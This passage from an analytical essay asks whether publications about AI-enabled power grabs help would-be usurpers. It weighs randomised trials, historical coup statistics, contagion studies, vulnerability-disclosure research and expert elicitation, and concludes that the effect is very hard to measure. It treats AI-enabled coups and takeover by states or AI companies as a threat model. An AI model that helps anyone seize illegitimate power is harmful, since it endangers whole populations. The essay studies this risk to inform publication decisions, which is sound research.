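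Publication also lets people know what others have read. If coups are coordination games, this shared knowledge could change their outcome. An officer who reads privately that a certain kind of order is illegal may still obey it, expecting everyone else to obey, but may refuse if the whole officer corps has debated such orders publicly. The consensus that Forethought hopes for would depend on shared knowledge, and so would a scramble for power. Ordinary trials rely on the assumption that treating one person doesn't affect the others, so they are designed to exclude the mechanism that may matter most.

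When participants influence one another, researchers usually assign whole groups, such as schools or offices, instead of individuals. For a publication, the group might have to be a country, and texts cross borders. Paskov and colleagues also report a suggestion to use natural experiments, such as products that companies release in stages for practical reasons. If translations of a report appeared in different years for reasons unrelated to politics, researchers could compare countries before and after each translation. But they would have only a few countries to compare, many officials read English, and AI can now translate a report in moments. More money could mostly solve the problem of contamination in a study of private reading, but finding an unexposed group for a study of publication is close to impossible even in principle.

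### Defenders who read the same text

Officials who read a published analysis of power grabs may change the rules and make the state harder to seize, whereas publishing a paper about a virus does not make the virus harder to grow.

Changes of this kind would make the results misleading even in a trial with perfect participants and a perfect control group. In the earlier example, an attempt succeeds with probability 0.20 before publication. Reading the analysis raises an attacker's chances by a quarter, but defenders respond with safeguards that halve everyone's chances. Attackers who have read it now succeed with probability 0.125, and those who have not with probability 0.10. The trial would correctly show that readers do 25 per cent better than non-readers, but not that both groups do worse than they would have done if nobody had published anything. Random assignment removes the influence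 of events that affect both groups equally, including the defenders' response.

Adding participants would not correct this error, so no trial that compares attackers with attackers can avoid it. But researchers could study defenders separately. They might send a briefing to a randomly chosen half of a large set of legislators' offices, procurement departments or AI companies' security teams, and count how many adopt a safeguard within two years. This would be fairly ordinary social science, because defenders outnumber plausible attackers, their decisions are often on record, and asking them to take precautions is legal. The trial would measure whether defenders act on the text, but not how much their actions reduce the chance that a power grab succeeds.

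The target also changes for reasons unrelated to the text. *Coordination, Learning, and Coups* (Little, 2017) models an army in which officers want to join a coup only if others join too. When a government survives an attempt, everyone learns that it is relatively strong, and officers may then hold back however dissatisfied they become, because each expects the others to do the same. In *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), a Democracy Paradox interview, Singh says that where the last coup succeeded, people are readier to believe that the next one will, and to support it. Either way, an attempt changes the conditions for later ones, so researchers cannot give every participant the same starting point, as biologists can with fresh dishes of cells.

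### AI that did not exist yet

A trial in 2025, before the AI that Forethought describes existed, would probably have found that the parts about AI gave attackers no practical help. That finding might have been right for 2025 without showing whether those parts would help attackers in 2028. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues said that safety researchers often have this difficulty. A study measures how well people use AI now, but a developer deciding whether to release a model wants to know how well they will use it in a few years.

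In a November 2026 forecast from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. The forecast rests mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company, Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues published in haste and acknowledge possible modelling errors, but they doubt that any would overturn the main conclusions. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the probability of an acceleration as large as the one they now infer below 4 per cent. Such large revisions make it hard to schedule a trial around the arrival of a particular capability.

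If the forecast is right, this obstacle is temporary. Lifland and colleagues say such AI could automate all white-collar work, which would include much of the planning and hacking that worries Forethought. It would not by itself provide the robot soldiers that Davidson describes as the most extreme case, so some parts of the analysis would remain untestable for longer.

Even a trial that waited for the technology might produce results too late to influence a decision to publish or to build safeguards, since Active Site's team worked on its trial for more than a year. And if a few people kept the most capable systems to themselves, outside researchers could not test how a reader would use them. The researchers would need access from a company whose own leaders they would be studying as potential usurpers.

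### An idea cannot be taken back

A tool supplies skill each time someone uses it, and researchers can take it away. This allows a crossover trial, in which each participant does one task with the tool and a similar task without it. Crossover trials suit experts because each person serves as their own control. Experts differ so much in ability that two randomly chosen groups may not be comparable. A text can be tested only with the unaided task first, because a general who has read an analysis cannot then do a task as though they had not read it.

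Researchers can partly solve this by having everyone do a first task without the text, giving the text to a random half, and comparing how much the two halves improve on a second task. Practice would help both halves equally, so any extra improvement would come from the text. This requires more participants and a second task of equal difficulty, which makes the trial harder to run but doesn't rule it out.

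A deeper problem is that a text can also affect motive. In every biology trial so far, the organisers told participants what to attempt and usually paid them for their time. That is sensible when the aim is to learn whether people can do something, but it sets the chance of an attempt, a, at 1 for everyone. The trial can then only measure a change in s, the chance that the attempt succeeds. If a publication is dangerous mainly because it gives someone the idea of a power grab, a trial with this design cannot detect that danger.

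Asking people about their motives afterwards does not reliably reveal why they acted. Singh told Democracy Paradox that he interviewed coup-makers for around six hours each and spoke to others who knew them, but still could not establish their motives. Some convincingly said they had responded to an elected leader's undemocratic behaviour, but he then found that they had begun plotting years before it. If long interviews cannot show whether a president's conduct led to a coup, they are unlikely to show how much influence a report had on someone who may have only skimmed it.

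Actual coup attempts don't reliably show whether a publication helped the plotters either, because a plot can resemble a published analysis whether the plotters used it or the author correctly described what plotters do anyway. The reviewer for Good Authority joked that failed plotters should have read Singh's *Seizing Power*, but stressed that Singh did not intend it as a recipe book. Two years after the book came out, according to Orbach, the Turkish rebels did just what Singh would have recommended. They failed, and Orbach offers no evidence that they had read the book.

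Researchers could at least measure beliefs in ordinary readers. They could, for example, ask a random half of a sample to read an analysis, then ask everyone how feasible a takeover seems or how widely they think others would resist one. This would be cheap and fairly safe, and it would detect a shift in expectations, which matters if Singh is right. But researchers would still have to guess whether a general's decision would change in the same way as a student's opinion. Participants would also know what they had just read and might give the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

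### Ethics and law

If the outcome were a real power grab, every success would be a crime and possibly a national disaster, and no ethics committee could approve the study. Biologists face the same obstacle, since nobody would run a trial whose outcome was a real epidemic, but they can use a safe substitute. Researchers on power grabs have only weaker substitutes, such as written plans and role-play, and even these carry risks for the people best placed to take part. In many countries, a serving officer who agreed to think through the overthrow of a government, even as an exercise, could face dismissal or prosecution.

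Withholding the text is also open to objection, because a team that believed its analysis would help legislators or security staff prevent a coup would be denying half of them a warning. Medical researchers justify a control group by uncertainty about whether a treatment works, and the same reasoning applies here, since nobody knows whether these publications do more good than harm. Researchers could also give the control group the text at the end of the trial, an acceptable delay if the danger is years away.

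The results could be hazardous as well. If a trial found that one of several analyses greatly improved attackers' plans, publishing that result would show attackers which one to read. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, addresses a similar problem. It recommends that AI developers leave sensitive details out of their public reports and share them with an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, which then adds a statement to the report. This is reasonable for research on biological weapons, because a government institute is unlikely to commit bioterrorism. But Forethought lists heads of state among the people likely to attempt a coup. Researchers studying power grabs would therefore need to find a recipient that neither the government nor an AI company controls,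 or divide the details among several bodies so that none holds the complete results.

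## Statistics on real coups

Nobody can run such a trial, but political scientists have records of real coups going back decades. If a publication helped attackers a lot, coup attempts might become more frequent or succeed more often after it came out. Searching the records for this change would take little work and endanger nobody. It would also measure the publication's net effect, because the number of successful coups depends on what both attackers and defenders do.

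### What counts as a coup

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) presents a dataset that journalists and policy institutes often cite. It defines coups as illegal and overt attempts by the armed forces or other state elites to remove the sitting chief executive. An attempt counts as successful if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days. Powell and Thyne concede that this threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but the alternative is to judge whether the plotters got what they wanted, and plotters almost always claim to want democracy.

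Powell and Thyne merged 14 earlier lists, including one from Edward Luttwak's *Coup d'État: A Practical Handbook*, into a single list of 1,259 alleged coups. They confirmed 450, rejected 809 and added seven from news reports. The resulting dataset has 457 attempts from 1950 to 2010, of which 227 (49.7 per cent) succeeded. Many of the rejected events were plots and rumours without any visible move to take power. Large news outlets often miss these, and governments sometimes invent them to justify repression.

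The total has grown slowly since then. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes*, a July 2026 guide for American policymakers, puts it at more than 490. The news site Noon Post gives 492, with 220 in Africa. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a draft book, finds 245 successes up to 2024 in the same data, so the overall success rate is still about half. Attempts have averaged between six and seven a year since 1950, but only about 35 came after 2010, or little more than two a year.

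Those 35 were unevenly spread. According to Noon Post, there was an average of about one successful coup a year in the decade before 2021, then five in 2021, four in Africa and one in Myanmar. In late 2025, soldiers took power in Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau and tried but failed to take it in Benin. On 29 August 2026, soldiers fought forces loyal to the junta in Niger's capital for several hours, until the defence ministry said it had regained control (allAfrica, *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers*, 2026). Powell and Thyne provisionally added the attempt to their data the same day and promised to code the outcome within a week. They also announced "substantial revisions" to the whole dataset.

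A broader definition gives a much higher count. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, lists 1,161 events from 1945 to early 2026: 472 realised coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. Excluding conspiracies leaves 880, nearly 80 per cent more than in Powell and Thyne's data. The Cline Center's data start five years earlier and also include auto-coups, in which leaders illegally extend their own power. The Cline Center classifies the storming of the US Capitol in January 2021 as both an auto-coup and a "dissident coup".

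These totals also depend on when someone looks them up. In updates in January 2025 and February 2026, the Cline Center added 161 events. It found 113 of them by reviewing other researchers' lists, including 66 that Powell and Thyne had discarded. Reviewing past events therefore raised the total by about 11 per cent in just over a year. This affects comparisons over time very little if the new events are spread evenly, but it could easily hide or mimic a small effect if researchers have better sources for some periods than others.

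For AI-enabled coups, the choice of definition matters even more. Of the people Forethought considers most likely to stage one, only military officials clearly fit Powell and Thyne's definition. A head of state who grabs more power isn't unseating the executive, and Powell and Thyne removed 52 such cases from their list. The leader of a private company isn't part of the state apparatus. Researchers who relied on this dataset could therefore miss a successful AI-enabled coup.

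### How long it would take to see a change

Suppose that the world sees six attempts a year, close to the average since 1950, and that they occur independently at a steady rate. The number of years of data needed on each side of a publication date is then roughly:

T = (z₁ + z₂)² × (r₁ + r₂) / (r₂ − r₁)²

Here r₁ and r₂ are the yearly numbers of attempts before and after publication. The first factor is 7.84, as in the biology trials. If publication raises attempts by 10 per cent, from 6 to 6.6 a year, the formula gives 7.84 × 12.6 / 0.36, or about 275 years of data on each side of publication. If publication doubles attempts, the formula gives 7.84 × 18 / 36, or about 4 years on each side. With a starting rate of two attempts a year, which is closer to the rate since 2010, these periods are three times as long.

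| Rise in attempts after publication | Years needed on each side, at 6 attempts a year | Years needed on each side, at 2 attempts a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 275 | 825 |
| 25% | 47 | 141 |
| 50% | 13 | 39 |
| 100% | 4 | 12 |

Powell and Thyne's data begin in 1950, so the record is far too short to detect a 10 per cent rise in coups. Coups also come in waves, which means an even longer record is needed. There were 12 successful coups in 1963 and 12 in 1966, compared with about one a year in the 2010s. If someone had published a widely read analysis of coups in 2020, the rise to five successful coups in 2021 would have looked like a large effect of that publication.

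A publication could also make coup attempts more likely to succeed without changing how many there are. Detecting a rise in the success rate from 50 to 55 per cent would take about 1,560 attempts before publication and as many after it, which at six a year means 260 years of data for each period. Powell and Thyne noticed that 12 of the 18 attempts from 2003 onwards had succeeded, well above the earlier average. But this may have been chance, because with so few attempts the 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 41 to 87 per cent.

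Even a large effect on some plotters could make little difference to the total number of attempts. Salah Ben Hammou, who studies military coups, blames the Niger attempt largely on a worsening insurgency. The alleged participants included frontline soldiers from a region where the army has suffered some of its heaviest losses, and other troops had mutinied the year before over living conditions and supply shortages. A think tank's analysis is unlikely to have much influence on people in that position. If only one attempt in ten came from people whom a publication could influence, and the publication doubled their attempts, the world total would rise by 10 per cent. Detecting that rise would take the full 275 years.

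### No recorded AI-enabled coup

No AI-enabled coup has happened so far. The recent attempts in Madagascar, Guinea-Bissau, Benin and Niger all relied on soldiers. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that AI can strengthen propaganda and false information, which might help a coup within hours, but that is far from replacing the people whose cooperation a coup needs.

The absence of AI-enabled coups so far is weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose that ten countries had been exposed to the danger for five years, making 50 country-years without such a coup. If the risk in each country-year is p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)⁵⁰. This falls to 5 per cent when p is just under 6 per cent, so seeing no coups would be unlikely only if the risk were higher than that. The rule of three, a statistical shortcut, estimates the upper limit of a 95 per cent confidence interval by dividing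 three by the number of observations without an event, which here gives 3/50, or 6 per cent.

This limit excludes very few estimates of the risk. A country with a yearly risk of 6 per cent would have a 46 per cent chance of an AI-enabled coup within a decade. Davidson's "very made up" figure of 10 per cent for the United States is well within the limit unless he meant it to cover less than two years.

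The data are equally uninformative about the effect of publications. If the true risk were 1 per cent a year, the chance of seeing no cases in 50 country-years would be about 61 per cent. If a publication had doubled that risk from the start, the chance would still be 36 per cent. Lowering the upper limit on the annual risk to 0.1 per cent would take 3,000 country-years without a case, or 15 years with all of the world's roughly 200 countries exposed.

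Even the 50 country-years are generous, because years before the necessary AI existed provide no evidence about how likely an AI-enabled coup is afterwards.

### Whether coups spread from country to country

Ordinary coups have happened often enough to test the related question of whether a coup in one country makes coups elsewhere more likely. A successful coup in a neighboring country shows would-be plotters that a coup can succeed, more vividly than a report could. If examples had a large effect on plotters, that effect should be detectable in the historical record.

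After half a century of research, political scientists still disagree about whether a coup in one country makes coups in others more likely. Good Authority's *Are coups really contagious?* (2021), by Powell and Ben Hammou, reviews the main studies. In 1975, Richard Li and William Thompson found in a global sample that it does. James Lutz and Tormod Lunde found the same among neighbouring countries in Africa. But Fabrice Lehoucq and Aníbal Pérez-Liñán, using 106 years of data from Latin America, found that a coup made coups in neighbouring countries less likely.

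Miller, Joseph and Ohl (2018) argued in *Are Coups Really Contagious?* that earlier methods could not distinguish three reasons why coups might occur close together: coup-prone countries may be neighbours, a common shock may hit several countries at once, or one coup may help to cause another. They used statistical models that account for links between countries, and extreme bounds analysis, which repeats an estimate with many combinations of other possible causes to see whether the result holds. Across nearly 1.2 million models, they found no evidence that coups spread, although protests do.

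Naunihal Singh, whose theory of coups as coordination games appeared earlier, agrees. In *The Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), he argues that a burst of nine attempts in 12 months was a coincidence among coup-prone countries. West African officers who had plotted coups told him they knew about coups abroad but based their decisions on conditions at home.

Powell and Ben Hammou have since reached the opposite conclusion. In allAfrica's *Coup Contagion?*, from December 2025, they report from a forthcoming study that plotters pay close attention to coups elsewhere but may wait years before they act, whereas statistical tests usually look for an effect within one to three years. Egypt's Free Officers overthrew their king in 1952, and the first successful imitation in the region, in Iraq, came six years later. Others followed in Yemen, Libya and Sudan between 1962 and 1969. Would-be imitators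 acted only once Egypt's new leader, Gamal Abdel Nasser, had become a regional hero and they had the means.

The usual tests would miss all of these cases. But allowing for a longer delay gives other causes more time to intervene and makes it easier to find some earlier coup that resembles a later one. The Free Officers example is persuasive because the imitators openly modelled themselves on the Egyptians, not because of any statistical pattern.

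Governments learn from coups too. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Revisiting Coup Contagion* (2023) reports that within a day of the army removing Gabon's president in August 2023, the president of neighbouring Cameroon had reshuffled senior defence officials, and Rwanda's president had retired 12 generals and dozens of other officers. If such precautions work, a coup might inspire plotters elsewhere without leading to more coups. The paper calls the statistical evidence for contagion "consistently underwhelming" but suggests that successful containment may be part of the reason.

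If the same were true of a publication, its net effect would be near zero even though attackers had learned something. Someone deciding whether to publish could accept that. But presidents who fear losing power react to a coup in a neighbouring country within hours, and they may not react to a report at all. The responses that offset a coup's example may therefore not offset a publication.

### Why publications and coups may rise together

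People write about coups when coups seem likely. Powell and Ben Hammou's review followed the coups of 2021, and the Foreign Policy Research Institute published its essay a few months after the coups in Niger and Gabon. In 2023, the United Nations Development Programme published a report on the resurgence of coups, which it followed with a policy paper on the events in Madagascar, Guinea-Bissau and Benin (UNDP (2026)). The number of publications and the number of coups would therefore tend to rise together even if no plotter had ever read any of the publications.

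This is confounding, in which something else influences both the supposed cause and the supposed effect. The bias can also run the other way. If authors publish when coup attempts are at their peak, attempts will probably fall afterwards whatever they write. Luttwak's handbook came out in the late 1960s, just after the worldwide peak in attempts, so someone who simply compared the years before and after might conclude that the book had reduced coup attempts.

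Researchers usually deal with confounding by controlling for other causes, but they have proposed about a hundred possible causes of coups and have no standard model. Some of those causes also change quickly. In Benin, according to survey data that Ben Hammou and Powell cite, support for military rule rose from under 11 per cent in 2013 to 19 per cent in 2021 and about a third by 2025. If an analysis of coups had been published in 2021, it would be hard to separate its effect on later events from the effects of that shift and of what Powell and Ben Hammou see as weak international punishment of coup leaders.

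Confounding is even harder to avoid with AI-enabled coups. Forethought published its analysis because it expects AI to make power grabs easier. If it is right, the risk will rise after 2025 whether or not anyone reads the report, so a later increase in power grabs would support Forethought's prediction without showing that the report contributed to the increase. To isolate the report's effect, researchers would need countries with the same AI but without the report, which a trial could not find either.

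### Better data from software and advertising

Security researchers have a similar question about publishing software flaws, and much better data to answer it. *Before We Knew It* (Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraș, 2012) used records of the files that 11 million computers had downloaded to identify 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before public disclosure, for an average of 312 days. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times.

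That figure is the extreme case, and disclosure may not have caused the whole increase. But Bilge and Dumitraș could count the attacks before and after disclosure. Each flaw has its own disclosure date, so a wave of attacks that coincides with one date by chance is unlikely to coincide with all of them. Security software also records failed attempts, whereas historians may never hear of an abandoned coup plot.

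With this kind of data, researchers can estimate the effect of publishing more or less detail. Sabyasachi Mitra and Sam Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared flaws that their discoverers had fully disclosed to the public with flaws disclosed through more limited channels. Full disclosure led to earlier attacks that reached more of the potential targets, but it did not change the total volume of attacks. The flaws were not randomly assigned to either kind of disclosure, so the two sets may have differed in other ways. Still, Davidson and Hadshar face the same question about how much detail to print, and coup researchers have no comparable study to help answer it.

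Even large randomised experiments can give imprecise answers. In *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), Randall Lewis and Justin Rao analysed 25 experiments, most of which reached millions of customers, by American retailers and financial firms. The firms chose at random who would see an advertisement and then recorded what people bought. In the median experiment, the confidence interval for the return on the money spent was more than 100 percentage points wide. An interval that wide could run from a 50 per cent loss to a 50 per cent profit.

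An advertisement's return is hard to measure because spending varies enormously from person to person, while the advertisement costs so little that a very small increase in sales can pay for it. In a hypothetical case, customers spend $10 each on average, with a standard deviation of $100, and the advertisement costs 20 cents per person. An experiment with a million people in each group would measure the effect on sales to within about 28 cents per person. If half of each sale is profit, the effect on profit would be known to within 14 cents per person. Since the advertisement costs 20 cents, the firm would know its return only to within about 70 percentage points.

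Lewis and Rao estimate that an informative advertising experiment can easily require more than 10 million person-weeks of data. They also warn that studies without random assignment face a crippling bias, because firms aim advertisements at people who are already likely to buy. Authors who write about coups when coups seem likely create much the same bias, and coup researchers have only a few hundred events and no random assignment with which to address it.

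### What the record can exclude

The record can still rule out a very large effect on ordinary coups. The rate since 2010 implies about four attempts worldwide in the 20 months after Forethought's report came out in April 2025, and the African cases already mentioned add up to four. If analyses of AI-enabled coups had made ordinary attempts ten times as frequent, there would have been nearly 40. Something else could in principle have suppressed dozens of attempts over the same period, but there is no sign of it.

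A doubling of the risk is much harder to exclude. It would have produced seven or eight attempts on average, but there would still be about a one in eight chance of four or fewer. So even if the four African attempts were the only ones in the world, they would be consistent with both no effect and a doubling. Another decade of data would narrow the range of plausible effects, but only if nothing else changed the rate of coups.

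More years of data on ordinary coups would provide little evidence about the actors who worry Forethought most. A head of state or the leader of an AI company might learn something from a report in 2025 and have no use for it until much more capable AI exists. If the delay were six years, as it was between the Egyptian and Iraqi coups, the effect would not show up until 2031. Measuring the effect from the record would also require several AI-enabled coups, and the first successful one might do the damage that the research was meant to prevent.

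## Expert elicitation

When events are too rare to count and experiments aren't possible, decision-makers usually turn to experts. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting probabilities or quantities from them. Its advantage over searching the historical record is that experts can estimate what the risk would have been if a text had never been published.

Researchers have elicited counterfactuals of this kind before. *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) describes a study of the North American Great Lakes, where ocean-going ships had brought in invasive species. Nine experts estimated what catches, angling and other uses of the lakes would have been in 2006 if those species had never arrived. Nobody can check those answers, but the experts also estimated 13 quantities for the real 2006, such as the weight of fish landed and the number of days spent angling, before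 the government released the figures. The researchers could then rely most on the experts who had done well on these closely related questions.

### How a structured elicitation works

The organisers first split the question into parts that people can answer. "How much will this report raise the risk of a coup?" combines who will read the report, what those readers already know and how much a new idea would improve their chances. Each part needs a stated time, place and unit. Otherwise, experts who agree about the facts may give different answers because they read the question differently.

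*A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, describes a procedure in which every expert estimates twice. To estimate the probability of a single event, experts privately write down the lowest plausible figure, the highest, and then their best guess. Starting with the extremes makes them think about evidence on both sides before they settle on a number. A facilitator then shows them one another's estimates and leads a discussion to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence rather than to reach agreement. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the organisers combine these mathematically. The organisers hold back background data until after the first round because people tend to stay close to any figure they have just seen, even an irrelevant one.

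In 2011, a US intelligence research agency started a forecasting tournament that tested the whole procedure. The results supported using diverse groups and letting them discuss their estimates. They also showed that past performance on similar questions can identify the most valuable experts.

Cooke's classical model, which Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed in 1988, turns past performance into weights. Experts answer the target questions and a set of calibration questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For each quantity, an expert gives a median and a range that should contain the true value 90 per cent of the time. If the expert judges uncertainty well, 5 per cent of the true values will fall below the range, 45 per cent between its lower end and the median, 45 per cent between the median and the upper end, and 5 per cent above it. The method measures the departure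 from this pattern as:

T = 2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ)

Here N is the number of calibration questions, pₖ is the expected share in each of the four bands, and sₖ is the share that actually fell there. The expert's accuracy score is the probability that someone who judges uncertainty perfectly would get a T at least this large by chance. For example, if an expert answers ten questions and two true values fall below the expert's ranges, three in the lower band, four in the upper band and one above the ranges, the score is about 0.31. If three fall below, two in each middle band and three above, it is about 0.002.

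A second score rewards narrow ranges, and an expert's weight is the product of the two scores. Within a panel, accuracy scores often differ by factors of thousands or more, while narrowness scores differ by a factor of about three, so an expert can't make up for being wrong by giving narrow ranges. Experts below a cut-off get no weight, as happened to seven of the nine in the Great Lakes study.

Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 studies that used this method between 2006 and March 2015. Of the 320 experts, all established in their fields, only 87 scored above 0.05, the conventional threshold below which statisticians reject a hypothesis. Still, when the researchers set weights using some of the calibration questions and tested them on the rest, performance-weighted panels beat equally weighted ones in 26 of the 33 studies. Asking experts to rate one another is a poor substitute, because the ratings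 follow seniority and publications rather than accuracy.

These tests, however, used calibration questions. The true answers to the target questions later became available in only two of 45 earlier studies, and in none of the 33. This is to be expected, since people use elicitation when they have no data, but it leaves almost no evidence of how accurate the method is on the questions that matter most.

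Expert elicitation has a poor record on political violence, the field closest to coups. In *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, Calleo (2026) re-analysed a panel whose 21 calibration questions covered terrorist attacks, insurgencies and high-casualty conflicts in eight regions. All 15 experts who answered every question had calibration scores below 0.001. The method for combining their answers then gave one expert 98.2 per cent of the weight, so the panel's combined judgment was almost entirely that person's.

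Calleo also identifies a flaw in the standard score that makes such panels look worse than they are. The score treats calibration questions as independent, but a worldwide surge in violence would push many of the true values in the same direction. An expert who failed to foresee the surge would then seem to have made many separate mistakes. On Calleo's main estimate, the 21 questions carried about as much information as 11 independent ones. Allowing for this raised the scores, but even the best expert only came close to 0.05, and the panel still did badly.

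### Forecasts of the Active Site trial

The best available test of expert judgment about uplift comes from the Forecasting Research Institute. Before the results of the Active Site laboratory trial of novices came in, the institute asked 77 people to forecast them: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the outcome in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The forecasts below are medians for the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks, and the last two columns are calculated from these medians.

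| | Internet only | Internet and AI models | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% | 15 | 2.3 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 | 1.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 | 2.0 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 | 0.8 |

The virologists know the laboratory work best, but their predictions were furthest from the actual success rates, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for beginners. The biosecurity experts came between the other two groups. But the sample included only 17 virologists, and none of the differences between groups was statistically significant. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the respondents, the three groups kept the same order in just over 75 per cent of the draws. This is modest evidence that skill in forecasting helps more than knowledge of the subject.

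The order also depends on what the forecast is for. Uplift is the difference that the models make, and on that the virologists did no worse than the others. Their medians imply that models would multiply the success rate by 1.3, which is closer to the observed 0.8 than the superforecasters' 2.0. In percentage points the superforecasters were slightly closer. (A gap between two medians can differ from the median of each person's own gap, so these comparisons are rough.)

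The trial was too small to show whose uplift forecast was right, since its 95 per cent interval contains every ratio in the table. It does show that the forecasts for the group with models were far too high. The interval for that group's true success rate has an upper limit of about 13 per cent, below even the superforecasters' forecast of 16 per cent.

One of the trial's organisers, writing for METR, argues that such forecasts are valuable because the result can be compared with them. Before the trial, experts disagreed widely about how well novices would do without AI. Without recorded forecasts, experts on each side could have decided afterwards that they had roughly expected the result.

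A trial of novices is useful to a policymaker only as evidence about the risk of a catastrophe, and the researchers had to rely on opinion to estimate that risk. They asked respondents how likely it was that in 2028 people would cause an outbreak, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3 per cent. A quarter of respondents said 0.005 per cent or less and a quarter said 1 per cent or more, a 200-fold difference.

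In a follow-up survey three months later, respondents imagined that a repeat of the trial in 2026 had found a success rate of 25 per cent with models and 5 per cent without. Their median forecast for an outbreak rose from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent, so a fivefold uplift in the laboratory slightly more than doubled the forecast risk. That is a reasonable guess, since a novice who can do the laboratory work still faces other obstacles and many outbreaks would not involve novices. But nobody has observed how uplift in the laboratory affects the risk of an outbreak.

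Accuracy on the trial also does not show whose estimate to trust. The 15 most accurate respondents, ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, put the risk of an outbreak at 0.18 per cent. This is below the median for all respondents, but the difference is tiny compared with the spread of opinion.

Sixty-five people answered the follow-up. After learning the real results, 26 lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. The forecasts were also closer together. However, respondents had also seen one another's forecasts, which may have influenced them as much as the results did.

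Experts asked about a publication on power grabs would have to rely more on opinion than the biology forecasters did. The forecasters started from a measured result and had to guess only what it meant for the world. For a text on power grabs, experts would have to guess what readers learn from it, how much that improves their chances of success, and how that changes the overall risk.

### How experts have judged dangerous publications

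The best-known attempt to have experts judge particular texts before publication concerned two papers on H5N1 bird flu. In autumn 2011, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, reviewed the two manuscripts, one from Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands and the other from Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin. Both described altered viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, a common stand-in for humans in flu research. The board recommended that the journals publish the main findings but omit details that could help someone misuse them.

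The NSABB reversed this advice at a meeting on 29 and 30 March 2012. According to its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), members voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 for communicating the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's revised paper, but not as it was written. The board wanted several scientific clarifications first, and it wanted the paper to leave out some additional information. *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* (CIDRAP News, 2012) reported that the board had heard this information from Fouchier.

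Between the board's two decisions, the researchers revised their papers after presenting unpublished data at a World Health Organization meeting in February. At a public discussion that month, Fouchier explained that his virus was less lethal and less contagious than people generally thought (CIDRAP News, *With new data, NSABB may revisit H5N1 studies*, 2012). The board also heard a classified security briefing, and it learned more about how the virus was evolving in nature, which made the papers look more useful for spotting dangerous strains. The board had earlier planned to send the missing details only to scientists who needed them, but the February meeting concluded that nobody could set up such a system quickly.

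Readers therefore cannot tell how much of the reversal reflected a lower estimate of the danger. Some members may have thought the texts safer, others more valuable, and others may have seen no workable alternative to full publication. Probabilities for each of these judgments would have helped readers tell them apart, but the board did not publish any.

Eighteen people read the same manuscript by Fouchier and questioned him about it. Twelve concluded that the information was "not immediately enabling", because the viruses it described did not seem to combine easy spread with severe disease. The other six concluded that it was "immediately and directly enabling", because the viruses did seem to combine the two. The six also doubted that existing surveillance could make much use of the findings. The two groups disagreed about what a technical paper showed, in a field with established ways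 to settle such questions by experiment. Experts would have much less to go on in judging what a general might gain from an essay about institutions.

The choice of experts and evidence was also disputed. Michael Osterholm, one of the six, argued in a leaked letter that officials had picked the agenda and speakers to produce a reversal (CIDRAP News, *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision*, 2012). Osterholm directs the centre that publishes CIDRAP News. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which the board advises, rejected the charge (CIDRAP News, *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB*). Whoever was right, a panel's conclusion can depend on who briefs it, and outsiders cannot easily check whether it did.

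Both papers came out later in 2012. Nobody is known to have misused them, but that is weak evidence about which side was right. Even the minority could have expected years without an attack, since few people have both the skill and the desire to carry one out.

Four years later, the board received a much more systematic assessment of research that alters flu viruses and coronaviruses. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific spent eight months on it, and its principal investigator presented the results (Casagrande (2016), in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*). The team built a quantitative model of the risk from laboratory accidents. It multiplied the chance that an infection occurs outside containment, the chance that the outbreak escapes local control, and the consequences if it does. Some of the inputs had error ranges. For example, the team estimated that work with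 pandemic flu strains at a higher level of containment was 0.10 times as likely to infect someone as work with seasonal flu at a lower level, with a range from 0.07 to 0.15.

The team used a checklist to assess the risk from published information. It covered whether the findings could help someone cause harm, whether anyone had already published a method and how simple it was, and which actors had the ability and motivation to use it. Once a method was in print, the team counted its information risk as "already realized (none remains)". On this basis, Casagrande concluded that the remaining information risk was minimal for studies of flu viruses but significant for studies of coronaviruses, although a lack of suitable laboratory models held the coronavirus research back.

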